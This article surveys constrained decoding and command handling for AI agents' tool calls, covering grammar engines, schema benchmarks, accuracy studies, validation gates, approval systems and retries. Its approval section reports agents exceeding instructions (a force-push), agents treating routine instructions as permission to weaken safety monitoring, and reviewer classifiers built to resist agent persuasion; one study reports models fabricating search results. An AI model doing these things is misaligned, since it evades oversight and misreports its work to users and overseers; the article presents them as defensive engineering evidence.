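Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and the software has to check at every step which of them are legal. The grammar is defined in terms of quotation marks, braces and field names, but a model's tokens often cross the boundaries between these symbols. Suppose the model is in the middle of a JSON string and the candidate is the single token `"}`. The quotation mark ends the string, and the brace is legal if the string was the last field an object needed but not if it was an item in a list.

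The automaton needs a stack to decide such cases, which is a record of every object and list that is still open. JSON can nest to any depth, so there are unlimited possible stacks, and nobody can prepare a mask for each one in advance. Checking the whole vocabulary against the stack at every step is slow. In *XGrammar*'s tests (Dong, Ruan et al., 2024), an unoptimised version took 66 milliseconds per mask, while Llama-3.1-8B took only about 6 milliseconds to generate a token.

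XGrammar avoids most of this work by sorting the vocabulary before generation starts. For each position in the grammar's rules, it puts tokens into three groups: always legal, always illegal, and dependent on the stack. A token belongs to the last group if it runs past the end of the current rule, as `"}` does at the end of a string. With a JSON grammar and the Llama 3.1 vocabulary, only 1,134 tokens, fewer than 1%, fell into this group. XGrammar then works out which characters can follow each rule anywhere in the grammar and rejects tokens that fit none of them, which cuts the group to 120. During generation, it looks up the stored mask for the current position and checks only the remaining tokens against the stack.

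| Version | Time per mask |
|---|---|
| No optimisation | 65.8 ms |
| Merging equivalent states | 38.3 ms |
| Adding stored masks | 0.154 ms |
| Folding small rules into larger ones | 0.035 ms |
| Rejecting tokens by what can follow each rule | 0.018 ms |

The stored masks account for most of the gain. XGrammar also computes each mask on the CPU while the GPU runs the model. In a test with one request at a time, enforcing a JSON Schema raised the time per token from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds.

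*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports throughput for grammar-constrained decoding close to that of unconstrained generation for Java, Go, Python and JSON. Preparing the masks can still be slow. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* reports that earlier methods took tens of minutes for common grammars and that its own method is about 18 times faster.

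### Switching grammars in the middle of a reply

XGrammar compiles the complete grammar before generation, which suits applications that always use the same schema. But an agent's tools can change from one request to the next, and a single reply may mix prose with commands for several tools. XGrammar-2, which Li and colleagues built for agents, handles these two problems separately.

For replies that mix text and tool calls, the engine uses TagDispatch, which pairs each tool's opening tag with the grammar for that tool's arguments. An automaton scans for all the opening tags at once, and the model can write any text until it completes one. The engine then masks every token that would break the matching grammar, and lifts the restriction after the closing tag. This guarantees the format of any command the model begins, but the model decides whether to begin one, and can answer without calling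 a tool (abstention).

XGrammar-2 copes with changing tool sets by reusing parts of grammars. Two otherwise unrelated tools may both take a file name, for example, and the rules for a string are the same in each. The engine computes a fingerprint of every sub-structure and checks whether it already has the masks for that sub-structure. Li and colleagues tested this with 100 requests, each using a random selection from 1,908 tools. No request could reuse a complete grammar from an earlier one. The share of reusable sub-structures was 25% when each request had 10 tools, 80% with 100 and 96% with 500.

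Two further changes shorten the wait before the first token. The engine computes most masks only when the model reaches the relevant position, so it skips those for tools the model never calls. It also compresses rules such as "between 1 and 5,000 characters", which would otherwise need a separate state for every possible length. On a large collection of schemas, this compression alone cut preparation time from 535 to 5 milliseconds.

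On a set of realistic tool-calling conversations, XGrammar-2 took about 10 milliseconds to compile a grammar, while XGrammar (version 0.1.19) took more than 1,000. The paper's summary gives a more cautious figure of over six times faster. Latency over whole function-calling requests was about seven times lower than with XGrammar and at most 6% higher than with unconstrained generation. Throughput improved most on busy servers. Llama-3.1-8B went from 83 to 96 tokens per second with one request at a time, and from 738 to 1,938 with 128 at once. The largest model in these speed tests had 8 billion parameters.

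### How many real schemas the engines can enforce

JSON Schema has dozens of keywords for stating rules, and no engine in the largest comparison supported them all. Geng, Cooper and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas for that comparison, *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), from function definitions, open-source projects and configuration files. They tested four open-source engines (Guidance, Outlines, XGrammar and the grammar module of llama.cpp) and the services of OpenAI and Google.

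They measured coverage in two ways. Declared coverage is the share of schemas that an engine accepts without an error. Empirical coverage is the share for which it also produces an output that passes an independent validator. Each engine had one attempt per schema, with 40 seconds to compile the grammar and another 40 to generate. Empirical coverage varied widely:

| Engine | Function definitions | GitHub, 10–30 fields | GitHub, 30–100 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
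|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 90% | 65% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 7% | under 1% | under 1% |

The open-source engines and the baseline without enforcement were tested with a small Llama model, while OpenAI and Google used their own models, so the last two rows are not strictly comparable with the others. Outlines scored lower than the unenforced model on the GitHub schemas largely because it ran out of time.

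The engines scored similarly on function definitions, the column that matters most for an agent's tools. OpenAI and Gemini scored low in other columns because of schemas they rejected. When OpenAI accepted a schema, its output was valid 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the collection. XGrammar accepted 69% of the largest GitHub schemas in the table but produced valid output for only 28%.

A developer will easily notice when an engine refuses a schema, but may wrongly trust one that accepts a rule and then ignores it. Geng and colleagues checked for this with the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 categories of features. XGrammar allowed at least one illegal output in 38 categories, and Guidance did so in one. However, XGrammar refused schemas in only 3 categories, compared with 25 for Guidance. These figures date from early 2025 and are a poor guide to the current versions,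 but they show why a developer should test an engine on the schemas an agent will use.

Enforcing the format can speed up generation. On function definitions, Guidance took 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for the unconstrained model, because Guidance adds some of the text without running the model for each token.

### What strict modes promise in late 2026

In strict mode, providers apply constrained decoding on their own servers. Anthropic promises in *Strict tool use* that a command's arguments will match the tool's schema, and in *Structured outputs* that the tool's name will be valid too. Anthropic gives the example of a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers, where the model might send "two" or "2" as text instead of the number 2. Strict mode prevents this error, but it doesn't check that 2 is the number the user asked for.

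According to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, the company's older JSON mode ensures only that the output is valid JSON, which may still have the wrong fields. The Structured Outputs feature also ensures that the output follows the schema, and OpenAI recommends using this feature wherever possible.

Strict modes accept only part of JSON Schema. When OpenAI launched its version in August 2024, Willison noted that every object had to set `additionalProperties` to false. The current example for GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI still does this and lists every field as required. dottxt's *OpenAI Comparison*, from a company that sells a competing engine, lists four features that OpenAI limits or disallows:

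- optional fields
- `allOf`, which combines several sets of rules
- `anyOf` at the top level, which would let the whole output follow one of several schemas
- fields that can hold arbitrary JSON

Developers usually get around the first limit by making the field required but letting it hold `null`, JSON's marker for an empty value. Anthropic also supports only a subset of the standard. Amazon's Bedrock service, which offers models from several companies, immediately returns an error if a schema uses an unsupported feature, according to AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models*. Bedrock can take up to a few minutes to compile a new schema into a grammar, which it then keeps for reuse.

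These limits help explain why strict mode was not OpenAI's default at launch. Ted Sanders, an OpenAI employee quoted by Willison, cited the slow first request with each new schema and the unsupported features. He also said that failures under enforcement are rarer but "more catastrophic". For example, a model can keep writing line breaks endlessly, because JSON allows any number of them between its elements. In October 2026 a thread about endless newline characters in structured outputs was still active on OpenAI's community forum. Another user reported there that requests running in the background ignored the schema even with strict mode on. Neither complaint establishes how common such failures are, but a harness should limit the length of a reply and should not run a command that the limit has cut short.

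## Weighing what enforcement costs in correctness

Constrained decoding guarantees a command's format, but researchers have disputed since 2024 whether it makes the content worse. The claim that it does goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models on the same tasks under increasingly strict format requirements. The models answered in ordinary language, were prompted to use a format such as JSON, or ran in the provider's JSON mode, which enforced valid JSON. On three reasoning tasks, including school mathematics and joining the last letters of several words, accuracy mostly fell as the requirements grew stricter. On classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, models in JSON mode did about as well as with free text, and sometimes better.

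Two results suggest that masking was not the main cause. On the last-letter task, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the reasons came too late to affect the answer. On a mathematics test without any enforcement, the same model scored 76% in free text, 75% when the prompt only asked for JSON, and 49% when the prompt also specified the fields.

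The paper also tests GPT-4o-mini with OpenAI's schema enforcement, which was then new. With enforcement, the model scored 91.7% on mathematics, compared with 94.6% in free text, and 86.1% on last letters, compared with 83.1%. Rewording the prompt changed the scores by about as much.

### Separating the prompt from the mask

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effects of format instructions and enforcement separately. They gave six open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the same reasoning tasks with no format, with instructions to use a format, and with the same instructions plus enforcement. The instructions lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. The effect was statistically significant in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and 36 of these showed it with the instructions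 alone.

Enforcement raised the share of outputs in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. The scorer also searched malformed outputs for the answer, so a missing brace did not lower a model's score. Enforcement would have helped in a harness that rejects malformed commands.

Lee and colleagues link the loss of accuracy to a change in output length. About 71% of the formatted outputs were shorter than their free-text counterparts, and correct answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call raised accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Letting it reason in a hidden scratchpad before giving the formatted answer raised accuracy in 43 and lowered it in 11.

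Three small commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt requested a format. But enforcing XML, an unusual format, lowered GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics score by 59 points, and the model often wrote a placeholder instead of working out the answer. Enforcing JSON did not hurt its performance. The researchers suspect that its training for structured output covered only JSON.

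They also warn against extending their results to function calling. Their formats affected only how an answer looked, whereas a command's schema can determine which answers are possible.

### A valid booking of the wrong length

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. In the main experiment, three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters produced 15,000 generations, divided among five kinds of output. When the prompt asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs matched the schema and 19.7% of answers were correct. With an enforced schema that allowed only the answer, all outputs were valid and 11.0% of answers were correct. The share of valid but wrong outputs rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

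Part of this drop comes from the scoring. The 19.7% includes correct answers inside malformed JSON, which a harness would have rejected. The share of outputs that were both usable and correct fell from 12.0% to 11.0%, but the change varied widely by model. Two Qwen models lost 6.1 and 12.6 points, while SmolLM2, which produced valid JSON less than half the time without enforcement, gained about 16.

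Scoring can't explain the drop in correct commands in the calendar test. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 requests into commands for a tool called `create_calendar_event`. Every output was valid, with or without enforcement. When the prompt asked for JSON, 183 commands were correct (91.5%), but with the schema enforced only 96 were (48.0%). Of the 104 wrong commands under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the duration. One request was for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The enforced command had the right date, time, attendee and topic, but it gave `duration_minutes` as 180, which a calendar would accept and book as three hours.

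### Why a permitted answer should not become less likely

Nguyen and colleagues argue that masking alone cannot cause such a loss. Their argument follows from the previous section's formula for the probability of a whole legal output, here called y. Each share Zₜ is at most 1, so

P′(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(y)

Suppose a model would write the correct booking 60% of the time, a valid but wrong booking 20% of the time, and malformed text the remaining 20%. Masking redistributes that last 20% among the valid outputs, so the probability of the correct booking is still at least 60%. The wrong booking may get most of the added probability, because masking distorts the odds between valid outputs. Enforcement can therefore increase the number of wrong bookings without reducing the number of correct ones.

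The argument assumes that the prompt, expected format and any earlier reasoning stay the same, and that the grammar permits the correct answer in the form the scorer accepts. If the scorer accepts several forms and the grammar allows only one, masking can lower accuracy.

The formula describes random sampling, but most of the experiments used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. With greedy decoding, masking doesn't change an output that was already legal, because each of its tokens was the most probable one before masking and still is afterward.

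Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters on mathematics and last-letter tasks. With the prompt and format held fixed, models scored as well or better when the format was enforced than when it was only requested in the prompt. Some gains were large, such as Qwen3.5-9B's rise from 23.1% to 86.7% on last letters in JSON. But the scorer rejected JSON wrapped in a Markdown code fence, which a harness can easily strip, so such gains may overstate the practical benefit. When the models reasoned in free text and wrote only the answer in JSON, enforcing the format added at most 1.2 points for nine of the ten.

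Rules about the content helped more. Requiring exactly four letters raised Llama 3 8B's score from 53.6% to 71.0%. In one example, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a, a but then answered "oya", which the rule changed to "oyaa". A tool definition can include similar rules. A maximum of 120 for `duration_minutes` would have ruled out 180, but the model could still have written 60.

### Can both results be right?

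In Ray's calendar test, all 200 outputs were valid before enforcement. With greedy decoding, the same prompt and a grammar that permits everything the validator accepts, the enforced run would have produced the same 200 commands. Random sampling would have changed some of them, but it could hardly reduce 183 correct commands to 96. So something other than masking must have differed between the two runs. There are several candidates:

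- **The prompt:** The version printed in the paper names none of the six argument fields, yet the model supplied all six without enforcement. It almost certainly received further instructions, and the paper doesn't show whether both runs had them.
- **The order of the fields:** A validator accepts JSON fields in any order, but a constrained decoder may impose the schema's order. The model then writes the duration after different text.
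- **Whitespace:** An engine may forbid spaces and line breaks that the model would normally write, which forces it into a less familiar style.
- **Cleaning up outputs:** If the test software removed code fences before validation, some outputs that counted as valid would have been illegal under the grammar.

Ray doesn't report the field order, the whitespace rules or the sampling temperature. Judging by the pattern of errors, the cause may lie in how the schema or the engine handled numbers, since the duration is the only numeric argument of the six. The cause is also unclear for the two Qwen models in the main experiment, which lost accuracy even when only usable answers counted.

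The papers do not settle the question, because Nguyen and colleagues did not test the calendar task. Ray's result is good evidence that turning on enforcement in a real system can damage commands without causing any format errors, but weak evidence that masking itself did the damage.

### An answer schema that blocks every tool call

Developers can enforce a schema on an agent's final answer as well as on its commands, for instance so that another program can read the answer. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) describes a company's agent for analysing trade inquiries that stopped using its tools when a schema was enforced on its final answer.

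The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini and six open-weight models with 20 to 397 billion parameters. Every model called its tools when it had no answer schema. When the schema was also enforced, the open-weight models made no calls, even when a setting required one, while GPT-5.4-mini still called its tools every time. The comparison across models used one prompt, repeated five times per condition, which is thin evidence of a tendency on its own. However, more than 200 further queries to one Qwen model gave the same result, and the researchers found a mechanical cause.

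In the serving software they traced, the answer schema applied from the first token of the reply, which had to be an opening brace. Qwen models begin a tool call with a tag that starts with `<`, so the mask gave that tag a probability of zero. (JSON allows `<` inside a string, contrary to what the paper states, but there it would only be part of the answer's text.) Fine-tuning one of the models on up to 6,000 examples made no difference, since the mask acts after the model has computed its scores.

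The answers still satisfied the schema, so a harness that checked only the format would have passed them all. Some contained empty lists. One model filled a field with "Simulated Web Search Results", and others set a field called `need_search` to true without searching.

The remedy is to make two passes. In the first, the model has its tools but no answer schema, and the harness collects the tool results. In the second, the harness turns the tools off, adds the results to the input and enforces the schema. In the company's workflow, this raised the success rate from 0% to 100%, with five to eight tool calls per session. The second pass requires an extra model call, which rereads the results. Li and colleagues suggest that serving software could instead use a grammar that permits either a tool call or the final answer.

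### Losing the option to call nothing

Sometimes the correct choice is to call no tool. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested whether enforcement makes this abstention less accurate. (This is a different Lee from the lead researcher of *The Format Tax*.) Each prompt offered ten tools and told the model to answer "None" if none fitted. Lee ran each of 200 user queries with and without a suitable tool on the list, in English and Korean, on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

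A grammar restricts the words a model can use, and it also determines where the answer ends. To separate these effects, Lee compared three conditions with identical prompts. In the first, the model could write up to 256 tokens. In the second, the software stopped it at the end of the first line. In the third, it also had to choose one of the ten names or "None".

| Model and language | Correct abstentions: free | Stopped after one line | Restricted to the list | Correct tool choices: free | Restricted to the list |
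|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0% | 59.0% | 35.5% | 26.0% | 43.0% |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0% | 44.0% | 63.5% | 18.5% | 38.5% |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0% | 74.5% | 50.5% | 33.8% | 45.0% |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0% | 61.5% | 48.5% | 30.9% | 41.0% |
| 4B, English | 57.0% | 57.0% | 48.2% | 12.9% | 72.5% |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2% | 57.7% | 59.7% | 6.0% | 68.7% |

For the smallest model in Korean, stopping after one line lowered the score by 20.0 points, and the restriction to the list raised it by 19.5. Comparing only free and enforced output would have hidden both effects, because the net change was just 0.5 points. Overall, abstention became clearly less accurate in four of the six cases and didn't clearly improve in any. Tool choice improved in all six, so enforcement made the models more likely to name a tool, whether or not one was suitable.

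Compared with stopping after one line, the restriction also turned 698 wrong abstention results into correct ones. Of these, 545 had previously contained no readable answer, and none had been a correct decision that the scorer rejected for its form. Lee concludes that the grammar made outputs readable but did not improve the models' judgment.

The scoring probably reconciles the losses with the argument that a permitted answer, here "None", never becomes less likely. A free reply counted as an abstention if it contained "None" before any tool's name, even after an introductory phrase. The grammar forbade such phrases, so a model about to begin with one had to choose at once, and the most probable legal token could belong to a tool's name. Consistent with this explanation, the two larger models were more likely to lose abstentions when the grammar excluded more of the first token's probability.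 The smallest model showed no clear relationship.

These results apply most directly to small models that act as routers and must pick an entry from a list. An agent that can reply in ordinary text instead of issuing a command doesn't face the same forced choice. The prompts also left out the chat format that the models normally use, and the two larger models abstained more accurately when it was included. A developer who uses a list should include "None" on it, because otherwise the model cannot abstain.

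### Reason first, constrain late

The experiments support letting the model reason in free text and enforcing the format only on the part the harness parses. On the last-letter task, Qwen3-1.7B scored 9.8% when it reasoned inside enforced JSON and 65.2% when only the answer had to be JSON. For Qwen3.5-27B the gap was much smaller, 93.3% against 95.7%, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better with everything in JSON. Ray found a similar pattern in a small test of four models. An answer-only schema gave 26.8% correct, a schema with a field for reasons 36.5%, and free reasoning followed by formatting 40.7%. Ray's 91.5% for late formatting in the calendar test adds no evidence, because the software only repackaged the commands from the run without enforcement.

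Models with a separate reasoning phase can reason freely and still give a constrained answer in the same reply. The software leaves the reasoning unconstrained and applies the grammar after the marker that closes it. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) points out two ways this can fail. A model that runs out of tokens while still reasoning leaves no answer. A model that skips the reasoning never produces the closing marker, so its whole answer may escape the grammar unless the software handles this case at the first token.

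For other models, the developer can add a second call for formatting or put a reasoning field before the arguments, much as AutoGPT's template put "thoughts" before "command". The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens and can introduce errors, as Tam and colleagues saw with Llama 3 8B.

None of these studies compares free and enforced output on the flagship models of late 2026. The nearest evidence for large models is *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents into JSON. GPT-5.4 produced valid output 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values matched the reference. The matching was strict, so "United States" scored zero where the reference had "American". The benchmark has no run without a schema, so it can't show how enforcement affects correctness, but it shows that much larger models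 than Ray's still often produce valid output with wrong values.

These studies give no good reason to turn strict mode off for a large hosted model using its provider's own command format. A developer using a model of a few billion parameters, or a format the model hasn't trained on, should run the same tasks with and without enforcement and count the valid but wrong commands separately. In Ray's calendar test, that count rose from 17 to 104 while the share of valid commands stayed at 100%.

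## Checking, approving and running a command

Once a command satisfies its schema, the harness still has to find out whether it makes sense and whether the agent may carry it out. Take a billing agent whose user writes "Charge Rosa for invoice 118". The model issues this command:

```json
{"name": "create_charge", "arguments": {"customer": "C-1042", "invoice": "INV-118", "amount_cents": 4000}}
```

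Something can go wrong at every step from here to the result:

| Step | Question | Possible trouble with the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | Is this complete JSON? | The reply stops in the middle of the amount |
| Validate | Do the fields and types fit the schema? | The amount is "forty" |
| Check the meaning | Does the command fit the records? | Rosa has already paid |
| Authorise | May the agent do this without asking? | Payments need the user's approval |
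| Run | Did the service reply in time? | The charge goes through, but the reply gets lost |
| Return | What does the model need to know next? | The model reads "error" and charges Rosa again |

### Parsing, and AutoGPT's chain of repairs

AutoGPT went to great lengths to rescue a malformed reply. The repair code in AutoGPT tried these steps in order and stopped at the first that worked:

1. Delete every tab character and parse what is left.
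2. Run a routine that corrects syntax errors.
3. Cut away everything before the first brace and after the last.
4. Ask an OpenAI model to rewrite the text as valid JSON.
5. Search for the outermost matching braces and start again with the text between them.
6. Give up and return an empty object.

The prompt for the fourth step told the model that it was a Python function named `fix_json`. *Auto-GPTのコードを解き明かす* (2023), a Japanese walkthrough of the April 2023 code, reproduces an early version of the prompt that described this function as "brilliant at guessing when the format is incorrect".

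The repairing model could guess wrong because it received the broken text and a template of the reply, but not the user's request. Suppose the billing agent's reply hits a length limit and ends with `"amount_cents": 40`. Adding the missing braces produces a valid command that charges Rosa 40 cents instead of 40 dollars, and later format checks won't detect the error.

Even the simpler repairs could change what a command did. Deleting tabs breaks a Makefile, a file of build instructions in which tabs are part of the syntax. Another repair deletes everything the model wrote before the first brace, which in the example in AutoGPT's code comments is an apology for not understanding.

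Returning an error takes another round, but the model then rewrites the command with the request and the history in its input. A harness can safely strip a code fence or the spaces between fields, since neither affects a name or a value, but it should return an error for any other problem.

Next, the harness compares the parsed command with the schema. AutoGPT's main loop called a validation function but ignored the result and ran the command anyway. Constrained decoding prevents most schema errors, but the harness should still validate each command, because some engines accept schema rules that they don't enforce.

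### Valid orders for the wrong meal

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Yin Li, 2026) measures how often valid output is wrong. Its benchmark, OrderBench, has 300 restaurant orders and a menu of seven items. For each order, the model writes JSON with the items, any allergies or diets the customer mentioned, and a status of accepted, needs clarification, or rejected for safety. Ordinary code compares the JSON with the correct answer. The orders are split evenly among ten categories, such as changes that apply to only one of two dishes, items that aren't on the menu, and conflicts with an allergy.

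Four open-weight models processed every order twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it. With enforcement, all outputs from all four models fitted the schema:

| Model | Exactly right: prompt only | Exactly right: enforced | Unsafe orders accepted: prompt only | Unsafe orders accepted: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83.0% | 81.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
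| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7% | 36.0% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31.3% | 30.7% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0% | 2.0% | 45.0% | 41.7% |

"Unsafe" here covers any order that the restaurant should not have sent to the kitchen, including one for a dish it doesn't sell. Qwen3 accepted an order for fries with cheese sauce from a customer who had just ruled out dairy. When another customer wanted two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, the model ordered avocado in both.

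The scoring was strict, so an order that left out a default size counted as wrong. GPT-OSS chose the right status in 98.7% of cases, so most of its errors were in the details. The menu was artificial, which makes the percentages a poor guide to any real restaurant. Li recommends checking each order against the catalogue and the safety rules, and refusing it if a check fails. For fields that affect safety, the software should ask the customer instead of repairing the order.

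### Checking a command against the records

For Rosa's charge, a few lines of ordinary code can look up invoice 118 and confirm that it belongs to customer C-1042, is unpaid, and comes to 4,000 cents. If the billing service already rejects charges for paid invoices, the check only avoids a failed call, but if the service accepts any well-formed request, the check may be all that prevents a wrong charge.

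Coding agents mostly face the first situation, because a command that names a missing file fails anyway. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent. About 8% of the commands relied on a false assumption, such as that a file existed or that a module contained a certain function. Recovering from a mistake of this kind took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens, and in 30% of the cases they traced, the agent never retried the command successfully.

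StateMirror is a checker that identifies the conditions a command depends on and checks them in the project without changing anything. If it can't tell whether they hold, it lets the command through. On 2,508 labelled commands, 94% of its warnings were correct, and its combined score implies that it caught about 72% of the bad commands. A check took 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 17.7 seconds for a language model acting as judge. In a live test on 79 tasks, StateMirror reduced running time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8%, and the agents solved about as many tasks as they did without it.

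Checks matter more when a tool carries out forbidden commands without returning an error. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied this in the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the cancellation tool checks that a reservation exists but not that the fare rules allow it to be cancelled. In 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had returned an error.

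The researchers put four read-only checks, which they call gates, in front of the tools that change data. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat with new random seeds found almost the same gain. In one task, the user gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, and those without them in at most 1 of 16.

Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 commands, all correctly. The gate for baggage rules blocked 42 commands, 40 of which were legitimate. A builder therefore has to test every rule separately. A gate also can't show the agent how to finish a task correctly. In one task, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. In a small test on retail tasks, where the tools enforce their own rules, the gates did not help. The newer GPT-5.2 still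 attempted forbidden changes and gained 10.4 points from the gates, though the researchers did not repeat that test.

If a gate itself crashed, this system let the command through. For a payment it is safer to refuse.

Some rules set when a command can run. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) describes a gate that blocked every command to change data until a verification step had succeeded. None of 467 such commands ran too early, compared with 4.3% without the gate, and the success rate stayed about the same (49.0% against 46.2%). An alternative design, which gave the agent different tools in each phase of the work, let 4.4% of these commands run too early and lowered the success rate to 20.0%. The verifier in *Prefix Executability* (2026) checks a whole plan before its first action and rejects it if any step uses a value that doesn't come from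 the prompt, the starting state or an earlier step.

### From "y -N" to automatic reviewers

A valid command may still need the user's approval. When AutoGPT asked for approval, typing "y" ran the command, "n" ended the program, and any other text went to the model as feedback in place of the command's result. Typing "y -5" approved the command on the screen and the next four, which the model had not written yet. In continuous mode, the user could only limit the number of rounds.

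Coding agents in 2026 use rules to decide which commands need review. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default has no network access and works in a sandbox that typically covers the current project. It needs approval to go beyond these limits, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session.

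Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Tools that only read or search run without review, as does anything on the user's allow list. Edits inside the project folder also run without review, because developers can inspect them through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them.

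Both companies have turned to such automatic reviewers because people approve almost everything. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, and OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it gets, so these figures don't prove that users are careless.

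An experiment in the same article provides better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

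The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The 13.6% may therefore be too low for an engineer working on a live system. The decline over a session is more reliable evidence, because the artificial setting was the same throughout.

Frequent approval requests also lead users to switch the protection off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Both companies found users who allowed every command beginning with `python`. This rule permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data. Claude Code's auto mode now suspends such broad rules.

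Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A quick first stage flags anything doubtful, and a second stage reasons about what was flagged. The second stage lowered the share of harmless commands blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous ones missed from 6.6% to 17%. The figures for missed commands come from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

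In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the project's history. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

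*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. An automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After the denials, the agent found a safer way in 4 cases and asked the user in 3, so a person had to answer 3 requests instead of 720. The reviewer also stopped 90.3% of artificial test cases in which agents overstepped their instructions.

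When either product denies an action, it gives the agent a reason. Claude Code returns control to the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI warns that its reviewer can be misled and doesn't check actions inside the sandbox. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. A payment is one such change, and the approval request should read "Charge Rosa $40.00 for invoice 118" so that the user doesn't have to look up a customer number.

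### A timeout after the payment has gone through

Suppose the user approves the charge and the harness waits up to 30 seconds for a reply. The limit keeps a stalled service from blocking the agent, but it doesn't cancel the request. The service charges Rosa after two seconds, and the connection breaks before the confirmation arrives. After 30 seconds, the harness has no reply and no record of whether the charge went through. If it sends the command again, Rosa is charged twice and pays 80 dollars in total. The company can refund the second charge, but it couldn't undo the repeat if the command had sent an email instead.

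The right response depends on whether the request could have taken effect:

| Error | Response |
|---|---|
| Too many requests, or temporarily unavailable | Wait, then retry |
| Service still down after several attempts | Stop and report it |
| Invalid arguments | Correct the command first |
| Timeout or server error while reading data | Retry, since repeating a read does no harm |
| Timeout or server error while changing data | Treat the outcome as unknown |

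Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested the last kind of error on nine models, using simulated services for billing, email and other jobs. One experiment copied the default behaviour of many networking libraries, which retry failed requests without notifying the model. The share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Builders should turn off these retries for any command that is unsafe to repeat.

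A better approach is to check whether the action took effect before retrying it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper that waits after an unclear failure and then reads the current state. If the full effect is there, the wrapper reports success. If it is missing, the wrapper retries, and if the state is unclear, it waits and checks again. In Rosa's case, it would find the charge and stop. The six strongest models in Jiapeng Li's tests usually checked first without such a wrapper, though their instructions told them to perform every action exactly once. In only 0.5% of runs, they repeated an action whose confirmation had been lost.

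However, when the first request was still in progress, the same models caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. Li proves that this can happen however many lookups the agent makes. Suppose the agent retries within T seconds if it finds no charge, and a new charge takes λ seconds to appear in a lookup. If the first request takes effect more than T + λ seconds after the timeout, everything the agent can observe before retrying is the same as if the request had never run, so it retries and both charges go through.

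Waiting longer works when the maximum delay is known and short. When Li's delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before looking again led to correct results in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes.

### Idempotency keys

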